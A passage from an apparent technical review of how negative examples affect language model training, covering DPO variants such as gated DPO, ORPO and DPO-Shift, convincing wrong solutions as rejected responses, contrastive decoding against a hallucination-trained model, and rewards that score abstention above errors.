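| DPO after supervised training on right solutions | 60.3 |
| DPO with the supervised term | 73.1 |

This comparison is some of the clearest evidence that negative examples help a model that has to write its own answers. Adding wrong solutions to training on right ones raised accuracy by 7.9 points, but only when the loss also protected the probability of the right ones. Without that protection, the model did worse than one trained on right solutions alone. Doing the supervised training first, as a separate stage, didn't help. Repeating the procedure on new solutions from the improved model raised accuracy to 81.6% after four rounds.

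The extra term also narrows the log-likelihood gap between preferred and rejected responses. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), their log-likelihoods were −126 and −222 with the term, and −166 and −350 without it. Preferred responses were therefore much more likely with the term, but the gap was 96 instead of 184. The paper reports that the term helps when the starting model has had too little supervised training, and its best model came from three epochs of supervised training followed by preference learning. This conflicts with Pang and colleagues' finding that prior supervised training made no difference to the term's benefit.

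Hong and colleagues' method, ORPO, combines the two losses from the start and needs no reference model. It adds a small penalty based on the odds of each response, p / (1 − p), where p is a length-adjusted likelihood. The 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 scored 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2 after ORPO, compared with 0.78% after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

### Removing similar pairs

Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement and leaves the loss function unchanged. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding the supervised term also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

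The score gave sensible results on these data, tending to be high for pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers and low for pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, reduced refusals.

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The method could discard useful near misses if the model represents them much like the right answers.

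### Weakening the penalty

Another approach is to reduce the penalty. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a number between zero and one. Yang and colleagues show that this generally raises the likelihood of preferred responses but reduces their lead over rejected ones. They recommend a multiplier close to one. At any point in training, the same multiplier applies to every pair.

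Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, instead weaken the penalty only for responses that the model already finds unlikely, where squeezing is worst. Their multiplier, or gate, is

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current model gives to the rejected response's tokens. At an s of 0.20 the gate is 0.99, so the penalty is almost at full strength. At 0.10 it is 0.5, and at 0.02 it is about 0.02. A second version bases the gate on the response's least likely tokens.

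Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train on the rejected responses too, with the ordinary supervised loss, before starting DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely when the penalty begins, so it causes less squeezing. Before DPO, models trained this way lost slightly more often than they won against models trained the usual way. After four epochs of DPO, they won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

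Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M with the HH-RLHF data. The table shows changes in log-likelihood relative to the model before preference training. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implied rewards towards a fixed target.

| Method | Lead of preferred over rejected | Preferred | Unrelated responses |
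|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Supervised training on both, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO and DPO-Shift produced the largest leads for preferred responses over rejected ones, but by making nearly everything less likely, including the preferred responses. Gating, which weakens the penalty at low probabilities, reversed the fall in preferred responses and almost eliminated the damage to unrelated ones. Cal-DPO came close without a gate, so gating isn't the only effective approach. Gating raised the likelihood of preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, though the size of the fall under ordinary DPO varied widely. For a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the likelihood of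 preferred responses under ordinary DPO hardly fell on one dataset and rose on the other.

The evidence that gating improves a model's answers is weaker. With GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges, gated models won 52% to 69% of comparisons with their ungated counterparts, but the test used only 30 prompts.

Unlikelihood training has a similar safeguard built into its loss. Its penalty lowers an option's score by η × pₖ instead of η × (1 − pₖ). In the worked example, penalising "salt water" at a probability of 0.50 has the same effect under both losses. But penalising "chlorine" at 0.05 leaves "salt water" at about 0.50 instead of raising it to 0.58, and "table salt" stays at 0.30.

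Gating goes a step further than simply removing a harmful penalty. As the gate closes, the rejected response drops out of the loss, which becomes approximately

−log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] )

Gated DPO trains against a wrong answer while the model still assigns it a fairly high probability. After that, it trains almost entirely on the correct answer, which is in effect positive-only training with a weight that decreases as the correct answer becomes more likely.

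## How plausible the wrong answers should be

Hamdan and Yuret got their best results with wrong options to the same question and their worst with unrelated text, so near misses seem to be the most informative negative examples. But likelihood displacement is most likely in pairs whose two responses have similar representations in the model, and a near miss resembles the right answer by definition.

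In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a programming example in which the task is to find the largest number in a list and the correct code is max(xs). One wrong answer, min(xs), returns the smallest number. Another, max(0, max(xs)), is a near miss that fails only when every number in the list is negative. Penalising the near miss could teach the model about that case, but it also discourages code that is almost entirely correct.

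"Plausible" can mean likely under the model, similar to the right answer, or hard for a judge to recognize as wrong. "Sodium" can be a likely answer to the question about compounds without resembling "table salt". "Table saw" shares a word with "table salt" but is obviously wrong. A proof that misquotes an obscure theorem may fool most judges even if the model would very rarely write it. Experiments that change one of these properties usually change the others too, which may be why their results conflict on which wrong answers to use.

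### Errors written to convince

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* describes a way to produce errors that are hard to detect. The researchers first trained a reward model, which scores the quality of a mathematical solution, on pairs of right and wrong solutions. They then used GRPO to train a second model, the generator, to write convincing wrong solutions. The generator's reward was:

| Solution | Reward |
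|---|---|
| Well formed, wrong final answer | 1 + 0.5m + 0.5j |
| Well formed, right final answer | 0.5j |
| Badly formed | −1 |

Here m is the reward model's score and j is another model's rating of the reasoning, both scaled between 0 and 1. A well-formed wrong solution therefore gets a reward of at least 1, and a right one gets at most 0.5. Bad form is penalized because the easiest way to be wrong is to leave out the final answer.

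In one example, the reward model scored a wrong solution from the generator at 3.34, a correct solution at 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution at −3.13. That doesn't prove that other judges would make the same mistake, because the generator was trained to score highly with this reward model. The generator's mistakes were mostly false facts, theorems or definitions inside otherwise coherent reasoning, while ordinary mistakes were mostly faulty logic. The generator's errors are therefore closer to "salt water" than the errors in most wrong mathematical solutions are.

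The researchers used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO and the target model's own correct solutions as the chosen ones. All three target models had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the published averages over seven tests, five of them in mathematics.

| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Then DPO with ordinary errors | Then DPO with convincing errors |
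|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Convincing errors helped all three models a little, and ordinary errors hurt all three. The published averages are too low because each is the sum of seven scores divided by eight. When the sums are divided by seven, convincing errors raised the averages from 45.06 to 45.59, from 36.73 to 37.36 and from 28.03 to 28.31.

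The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but none of these gains matches this. The figure equals the seven-billion-parameter model's lead over a different baseline, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate wrong solutions.

The averages also depend heavily on single tests. The seven-billion-parameter model gained almost five points on ARC, but its average on the other six tests fell slightly. Llama's loss from ordinary errors came entirely from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score there fell from 30.8% to 21.2%, no better than guessing among four options.

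A separate experiment gives stronger support for training on convincing errors. The researchers ran DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without prior reinforcement learning, and its mathematics average rose from 33.28 to 34.53. When they removed the reward model's score from the generator's reward, so that the generator was no longer rewarded for making errors convincing, the average fell to 32.32.

No experiment trained a model on the same correct solutions alone, so the results can't show how much the convincing errors add to positive-only fine-tuning. The DPO learning rate was also high, at 20 times the rate Cai and colleagues used, which could have made ordinary errors more harmful than they would be at a lower rate.

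### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

A rejected answer can also be paired with another wrong answer that is closer to the truth. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, trained Llama-3-8B by DPO on such pairs alone. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. Most runs used GPT-4o to pick the less wrong answer, and the best method using GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' measure of wrongness 70.9% of the time.

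The table averages their results over eight training sets of 4,000 pairs each. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 14.2 | 22.5 | 0.649 | 0.542 |
| Biographies | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.576 | 0.521 |
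| Knowledge puzzles | 55.5 | 58.7 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9 | 68.3 | 0.053 | 0.052 |

Across the four tasks, accuracy rose by 4.5 points and calibration error fell by 0.044. Each test had only about 40 to 60 questions, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

The better calibration may mostly result from the higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On biographies, accuracy rose by 0.053 and calibration error fell by 0.055, which is about what would happen if the model answered correctly more often and stayed just as confident.

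Training on wrong answers can teach a model to give right ones because DPO can push the model beyond both responses in a pair, as it did in Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings. For example, a model that learns to prefer shorter paths to longer ones may find the shortest path, even though every path in its training pairs was wrong.

Pairing wrong answers with right ones still helped more than using wrong answers alone. On the three tasks where Yao and colleagues tried both, pairs that ranked a right answer over a wrong one raised accuracy by up to 13.4 points on average, compared with about 7 points for the best results from wrong answers alone.

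The accuracy gains had almost no correlation with how often the judge ordered the pairs correctly. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found something similar in mathematics in *Decomposing the Delta*. They used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model on a four-billion-parameter model's solutions to 3,500 problems, trying all four combinations of right and wrong solutions as the chosen and rejected responses. The model scored about 71.1% before DPO and between 71.9% and 73.0% after it, improving even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. It improved most when the chosen solution was right and the rejected one was wrong.

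DPO can bring gains of around a point that don't depend on which answer is correct. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* found smaller gains than that from convincing errors, which is another reason to include a control with uninformative labels.

### Errors the model would make itself

The source of the wrong answers affects how likely the model is to produce them. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that train on the model's own responses, methods that penalise bad responses, and methods that do both. Each technique helped on its own, and combining them helped more. Penalties mattered most when the starting model was unlikely to produce the best responses, while supervised fine-tuning did about as well when those responses were already likely.

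Tajwar and colleagues also measured how DPO changed the likelihood of the chosen response. When they trained a small Pythia model on pairs of its own responses, both responses became less likely. When they trained a larger Mistral model on pairs from different models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. They attribute the difference to more distinct pairs and greater model capacity, but the two runs also used different datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity between the paired responses.

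Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed how the choice of responses affects a DPO step. Let W(y) be the share of comparisons that response y wins in the training data, and let M(y) be the share that the current model implies it should win. To a first approximation, a small step changes the log-likelihood of y by

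Δ log p(y) ∝ f(y) × [W(y) − M(y)]

where f(y) measures how often y appears in the data. The full expression also includes a factor for how sensitive the model's output is to its weights. A response becomes more likely if it wins more often than the model implies, and less likely if it wins less often.

At the start of DPO, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so M(y) is one half for every response. A wrong answer that always loses therefore starts with a gap of −0.5, whether the model would give it 30% of the time or once in a billion, even though only the common error is worth penalising. The formula also gives no update for an answer that never appears in the data, so training would not correct an error that the model makes often but the training set lacks.

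Both points favour the model's own errors. But the formula treats responses as independent, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Kim and colleagues found that training on a single pair also made a response similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely, while training on many pairs at once made many of the chosen responses less likely. Their larger experiments varied only the chosen responses, so they don't test which errors work best as rejected responses.

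Cai and colleagues tested that and found that a model's own errors were the worst source of negative examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on correct programs from GPT-4o, then ran DPO with more of GPT-4o's correct programs as the chosen responses. Every rejected program failed at least one test. One group of models trained on the same chosen programs without any rejected ones, a control that *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* lacks. The table gives average accuracy over four attempts, in percent.

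| Model size | Correct programs only | Own errors, from before fine-tuning | Own errors, from after fine-tuning | Errors from smaller Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 66.7–67.5 |

Fine-tuning with errors from smaller models as negative examples outperformed positive-only fine-tuning by 0.2 to 2.5 points at all four model sizes. Using a model's own errors did worse than positive-only fine-tuning at three of the four sizes. Results in mathematics were mostly similar, with smaller gains on MATH-500.

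Whether training on a model's own errors hurts it depends on the measure. After the 14-billion-parameter model trained on its most recent errors, it scored 2.7 points lower on its average attempt than after positive-only fine-tuning. But its accuracy was 0.8 points higher when it always chose the most likely next token, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts was 1.0 point higher. This suggests that penalizing these errors spread the model's probability more widely without making its best guess worse.

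### Likely, similar or hard to detect

Cai and colleagues also varied likelihood while holding the source of the errors fixed. Each source generated eight candidate programs per task, from which the researchers selected one with low likelihood under the 14-billion-parameter model, one with high likelihood and one at random. They kept a task only if the three programs were all wrong, passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. Unlikely errors worked better than likely ones for every source. With errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 63.14% for unlikely errors and 61.88% for likely ones.

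This seems to contradict the squeezing effect, which is worst when training penalises unlikely responses, but the two findings concern different ranges of probability. The 14-billion-parameter model gave its own recent errors a geometric mean probability of about 0.92 per token, and it gave the smaller Qwen models' errors between 0.68 and 0.80. Mouiche and Bahi's gate, which weakens the penalty where squeezing is worst, is centred on 0.10. The errors that Cai and colleagues call unlikely are still much more likely than that, so the best rejected responses may be those of intermediate probability.

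Likelihood doesn't fully explain the results. The 14-billion-parameter model's original errors and the 7-billion-parameter model's errors were about equally likely, at 0.80 per token, but training on the smaller model's errors gave a score two points higher. Cai and colleagues also tracked likelihoods and reward margins during training, and these didn't predict which source of errors would work best. It is therefore still unconfirmed that likelihood displacement causes the poor results from training on a model's own errors.

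In another experiment, they replaced the rejected programs with gibberish of the same length, or with wrong programs written for other tasks. This resembles Hamdan and Yuret's comparison of incorrect, irrelevant and unrelated answers.

| Model size | No rejected programs | Gibberish | Programs for other tasks | Programs for the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
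| 32B | 64.5 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as negative examples improved the smallest model by about a point and barely helped the others. Wrong programs for other tasks produced more than half of the full gain at every model size, and even programs with shuffled tokens beat gibberish. Much of the benefit therefore came from penalising program-like text, and using wrong programs written for the same task added at most 1.2 points.

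A wrong answer's similarity to the right one is separate from its plausibility, and its effect depends on where the two responses overlap. If they share an opening word for word, as in Setlur and colleagues' idealised pairs, the penalty falls only on the step that went wrong. Displacement, in which training also lowers the probability of the right answer, is a risk when the responses contain text that differs in position or wording but that the model represents in much the same way. If displacement is the main harm from near misses, adding the supervised loss on the right answer should prevent much of it.

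Studies that select pairs by a judge's score seem to contradict the case for using convincing errors as negative examples. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They got the best results when the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the prompt's average and the chosen response scored two above it. Trained on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than with the usual pairing of highest and lowest scores. When the rejected response scored only one standard deviation below the chosen one, the win rate was 34.63%.

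Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, likewise found that training on the pairs a model has most trouble telling apart hurts performance. They trained models on half of a preference dataset, measured the DPO loss on the other half, and discarded the pairs with the highest losses. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16%. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a three-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

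Differences in how the researchers knew that the rejected answer was worse largely explain the contradiction. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* used an answer key to confirm that convincing solutions were wrong. Xiao and colleagues had only the reward model's scores, so two responses with nearly equal scores may have been about equally good. A hard-to-detect error is useful when something other than the judge confirms it. Without that check, choosing hard pairs mostly selects those with the least reliable labels. Pan and colleagues also used unverified preferences, which may be one reason they saw little benefit from changing the rejected response once it was clearly different from the preferred one.

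### Correct answers marked as wrong

Looking for convincing errors also makes training more likely to penalise correct answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and a checker wrongly rejects 2% of the right ones. Only about 2% of the answers marked wrong are then right. If a filter keeps only the convincing answers from this group, passing 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, about 26% of the remaining "errors" are correct. These numbers are invented, but any filter that favours answers that look right will have this effect.

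*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* reports an experiment in which the generator's answers no longer had to be wrong, so correct solutions could enter the rejected set. DPO then lowered the target model's average from 33.28 to 26.99 in mathematics and from 57.93 to 49.76 on the two science tests. The generator's reward still favoured good reasoning, so some rejected solutions may have been better than the chosen ones.

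Lee and colleagues saw no such damage even when the preferred solution in every pair was wrong and the rejected one was right. Both solutions came from the same model, which had no special training to write impressive ones, so the quality of their reasoning may have differed less. DPO would then have had less to learn in the wrong direction. The high learning rate in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* could also have made the damage worse.

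Kim and colleagues' formula suggests that random mistakes are less dangerous than consistent ones. Suppose that many pairs compare "table salt" with "salt water" and that 30% of them have the labels reversed. Training stops changing the two answers when the model implies that "table salt" should win 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds of "table salt" over "salt water" would by then have grown by a factor of

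(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/0.1) ≈ 4,800

so the model would still learn a strong preference for the right answer. But if a checker accepts only "table salt" and always rejects "sodium chloride", the second answer never wins. The model then learns to avoid a correct answer, and nothing in the data stops its likelihood from falling further.

Mislabelling is hard to rule out as a cause when training on difficult pairs makes a model worse. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of their pairs, saw no improvement, and concluded that label errors weren't the main problem. The test shows that most of those labels weren't backwards. But if about half were wrong, reversing them all would leave about half still wrong and hardly change the results.

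## Whether negative examples reduce hallucination in generated text

Most of the experiments so far used problems that a model can work out, such as equations and programs. Hallucination usually involves facts, which a model either learned in pre-training or didn't. Negative examples can help far more with the facts it learned than with those it didn't.

### Outranked facts and missing facts

Sometimes a model has the right fact but ranks a wrong answer above it. The invented model that gives "salt water" a probability of 0.40 and "table salt" 0.32 is one example, and many of the errors that disappeared in Rana's multiple-choice test were probably of this kind. When fine-tuning has carried over an answer from another question, the model may still have the right fact too. In all these cases, penalising the wrong answer can put the right one first.

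Other errors occur because the model never learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. If training removed 100 of the wrong ones, the chance of the right date would rise from 1 in 365 to 1 in 265, and the model would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

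When a model doesn't know a fact, the only way to stop it from giving a wrong answer is to shift probability to an abstention, such as "I don't know". Marking a date as wrong doesn't do that, because the example doesn't present abstention as the alternative. The training also has to include abstention, either as a correct answer to imitate or as an outcome that scores better than an error.

### Contrastive decoding with a model trained to hallucinate

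Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, developed the closest counterpart of Likra that can write text. Their method, Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD), fine-tunes one model on false statements and subtracts its log-probabilities from those of an ordinary model at every token. If s is the question and the text so far, the score of a possible next token t is

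F(t) = β log p(t | s) − log p⁻(t | s)

where p is the ordinary model, p⁻ is the hallucinating model and β sets the weight of the ordinary one. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A token is eligible only if it passes a plausibility cut-off:

p(t | s) ≥ α × maxᵥ p(v | s)

With α at 0.1, a token must be at least a tenth as likely as the ordinary model's most likely token. This excludes the improbable strings that make a bare likelihood ratio unusable for generating text. It also protects grammar, because the hallucinating model writes grammatical sentences and the subtraction would otherwise penalise grammatical words along with false ones.

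Zhang and colleagues use the example of how many times Derrick Rose won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award, which he won once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary model gives "two" a probability of 0.50, "one" 0.40 and "three" 0.10, and that the hallucinating model gives them 0.65, 0.15 and 0.20. With β at 2, each token's new probability is proportional to p² / p⁻, where p is its probability under the ordinary model and p⁻ its probability under the hallucinating model. The probability of "one" rises to 0.71 and that of "two" falls to 0.26.

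The choice of β matters more for generating text than for ranking answers. When β is 1, adding up F over an answer gives Likra's score with an ordinary model as the positive head. But F is then zero for every token wherever the two models agree, so the softmax makes all the eligible tokens equally likely. When β is 2, the softmax gives the ordinary model's own probabilities where the two models agree. Zhang and colleagues used a β of 1 and no cut-off to rank supplied answers, and a β of 2 with an α of 0.1 to generate biographies.

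The ranking test used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target common misconceptions, so it mostly tests facts that a model ranks below a false answer. The ordinary model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the hallucinating model was its base version, fine-tuned on false answers. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the best answer scored higher than every false one.

| Model subtracted from Llama-2-7B-Chat | TruthfulQA |
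|---|---|
| None | 37.6 |
| Base model, not fine-tuned | 41.8 |
| Base model after 294 real hallucinations by the chat model | 39.2 |
| Base model after 1,000 false answers by ChatGPT | 39.1 |
| Base model after 10,000 false answers by ChatGPT | 46.3 |

The second row is a useful control because it uses contrast without any wrong answers. It accounts for nearly half of the 8.7-point gain, which leaves 4.5 points for the 10,000 negative examples. The smaller sets did worse than no fine-tuning, so these results show no jump like Likra's at a few hundred examples. Having few updates may be part of the reason. With 256 examples per update and five passes through the data, 1,000 examples gave only about 20 updates, and 10,000 gave about 200.

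### Two later variants

Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, changed how the hallucinating model is trained. They create "hard negatives" during training rather than using near misses that somebody wrote. At each step, they shift the input's numerical representation slightly in the direction that most reduces the likelihood of the false answer, then train the model to give that answer to both the original and shifted inputs.

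This raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.3% to 50.1%. Shifts in random directions lowered it to 38.3%, so the direction matters. But the shifted inputs hardly affected short written answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, exact matches rose from 46.5% with ordinary decoding to 50.9% with ICD and 51.2% with the new method. On Natural Questions, which come from people's real queries, the figures were 23.5%, 26.2% and 26.6%. Sheng and colleagues picked the best type of fine-tuning data separately for each benchmark, which inflates both methods' scores. They didn't repeat the control with an untuned base model, so we don't know how much of these gains comes from negative examples.

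Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, replaced the false answers with true ones. GPT-4o expanded short correct answers into full sentences, and the hallucinating model trained on these sentences with a changed loss on the words that contain the answer. Guo and colleagues describe the change as a penalty on correct tokens. Their printed formula simplifies to

L = −Σ log p(other tokens) − α × Σ log p(answer tokens)

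with α between zero and one. (This α is unrelated to the cut-off.) That loss never pushes the right answer down. It only gives the answer less weight, 5% in the best run, so the model learns to write such sentences without learning much about how to complete them correctly. If the formula is accurate, the method contains no negative examples in the usual sense.

*DHI* raised the average of three TruthfulQA measures to 53.2, compared with 50.5 for Guo and colleagues' own run of ICD. On the measure in the table above, it scored 41.9%, almost the same as Zhang and colleagues' contrast with an untuned base model, but it gave true answers a much larger share of the probability, 72.6% compared with 60.4%.

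All these methods run two models for every token. Zhang and colleagues report that ICD takes about 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, while Sheng and colleagues measured 2.9 times for ICD and 2.8 times for their own version. The two groups also report different effects on other abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' test, ICD raised accuracy on ARC from 66.4% to 67.3%. In Sheng and colleagues' test on ARC's Challenge Set, ICD lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 49.8%, while their own method left it unchanged.

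### Biographies

FActScore is a better test of generated text. A model writes biographies of 500 people, and a checker splits each biography into separate claims and compares them with Wikipedia. The first three columns of figures in the table are published averages. The last two come from multiplying those averages, so they are approximate.

| Method | Requests answered (%) | Claims per answer | Claims correct (%) | True claims per request | False claims per request |
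|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.5 | 45.7 | 63.8 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,500 true biographies | 99.5 | 29.5 | 28.7 | 8.4 | 20.9 |
| ICD, using 3,500 falsified biographies | 36.1 | 46.6 | 66.3 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| *DHI* | 41.2 | 49.9 | 68.1 | 14.0 | 6.6 |

ICD reduced false claims by about 9% without making the biographies less detailed. *DHI* had the highest precision, but it produced slightly more false claims per request than the unmodified chat model because it answered more requests and gave longer answers. Guo and colleagues also mention 3,500 falsified biographies when describing this test, so the run may not have used true text alone.

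Fine-tuning the chat model on true biographies more than tripled the number of false claims it made. Before fine-tuning, the model declined nearly two thirds of the requests for biographies. After training on examples in which every request gets a biography, it declined almost none, even when it knew little about the person. Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that the correct answers taught the model to stop abstaining, which fits these figures.

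That is a strong result against positive-only fine-tuning, but it doesn't fairly measure what negative examples add, because fine-tuning changed the model that writes the biographies, whereas ICD changed only the decoding.

### Penalising the false words in a summary

Training the model that writes the text removes the need for a second model. An early example is *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), in which Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt, ranked them by automatic estimates of accuracy, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. DPO trains on both responses in every pair, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the less factual ones.

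The cleanest comparison comes from summarisation. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four open models summarise news articles and chat conversations, then asked GPT-4o to mark every span that the source didn't support. Of 111,897 summaries, 64,219 had no marked spans and became the positive examples. In the other 47,678, only the marked words became negative examples. The baseline trained on the faithful summaries alone, and three other methods added the marked summaries:

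- Unlikelihood training penalised the marked words through log(1 − p), as Welleck and colleagues had done with repeated words.
- Gradient ascent reversed the ordinary loss on the marked words.
- Task vector negation trained a separate copy on the unfaithful summaries and subtracted its weight changes from the main model. This resembles Likra, except that it subtracts weights instead of scores and so produces a single model that can write.

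The table gives faithfulness scores from GPT-4o, on a five-point scale, for summaries of chat conversations.

| Model | Faithful summaries only | Unlikelihood | Gradient ascent | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.04 | 4.17 | 4.09 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4.17 | 4.34 | 4.18 | 4.23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4.53 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 4.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.58 | 4.75 | 4.64 | 4.76 |

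Unlikelihood training beat the positive-only baseline at every size, by 0.13 to 0.17 points, and it still helped when the negative examples had 70% of the total weight. Gradient ascent helped only when they had 1%. With more weight on the negative examples, the models trained by gradient ascent eventually stopped writing coherent text, as we would expect from a loss with no lower bound.

The comparison is imperfect because the marked summaries also added training steps. GPT-4o also both marked the errors and judged the results, so a model could score better by avoiding whatever GPT-4o tends to mark. AlignScore, a separate automatic measure of consistency with the source, also rose from 0.900 to 0.918 for the largest model with unlikelihood training, which partly eases that second concern.

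A third measure, BARTScore, mostly fell. Huang and colleagues suspect that penalising tokens makes this measure unreliable, since it depends on token probabilities. The score may instead have fallen because the summaries lost detail. They describe BARTScore as the likelihood of the source given the summary, and a vaguer summary makes its source harder to reconstruct. In their printed example, the baseline summary explains that a woman has no time to collect balloons because she must shop, cook and clean, but wrongly says that her friend provides the shop's address. The unlikelihood model's summary corrects the address error but leaves out the shopping, cooking and cleaning. One example can't establish a pattern, but measures of faithfulness alone wouldn't detect this kind of omission.

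In summarisation, the prompt contains the facts, so errors resemble cases where the model ranks a wrong statement above a correct one more than cases where it lacks the fact. The result therefore supports negative examples in a setting where they are most likely to work.

### Scoring an error below an abstention

Reinforcement learning can make abstaining the better choice when a model doesn't know a fact. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores a right answer +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model's answer is right with probability q, answering scores q − (1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above one half, so a model guessing at a birthday should abstain.

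The training used GRPO. Suppose two of the eight answers in a group are abstentions and six are wrong. Under this three-level reward, each abstention gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so the model learns to abstain. Under a two-level reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer, all eight score the same and the group has no effect on training. When a group contains right answers and abstentions but no wrong answers, both rewards discourage abstaining.

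All the models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table gives average percentages across CRAG and three other question sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without access to documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Supervised, correct answers only | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
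| Reinforcement learning, two-level reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, three-level reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Fine-tuning on correct answers alone again increased wrong answers and eliminated abstention. The third row is also positive-only fine-tuning, but Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, made "I don't know" the answer to imitate. This cut wrong answers by more than half compared with ordinary supervised training, so positive examples can teach a model to abstain. The three-level reward did better still, with 11 points more right answers and 13 points fewer wrong ones.

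That advantage can't be attributed to negative examples alone, because reinforcement learning also changes whose answers the model trains on and how often they are refreshed. The two reinforcement learning runs both penalise wrong answers and differ only in whether an abstention scores better than an error. Scoring abstentions higher reduced wrong answers by 43 points, so penalising errors isn't enough if abstentions are penalised equally.

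Wei and colleagues' DPO experiment comes closer to testing the effect of wrong answers. Its training pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer for unknown facts, and a right answer above a wrong one for known facts. With documents available, the DPO model gave wrong answers 51.1% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the supervised model that learned "I don't know" by imitation. Adding wrong answers as rejected responses therefore did not help when the pairs stayed fixed. Rebuilding the pairs after each round lowered the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

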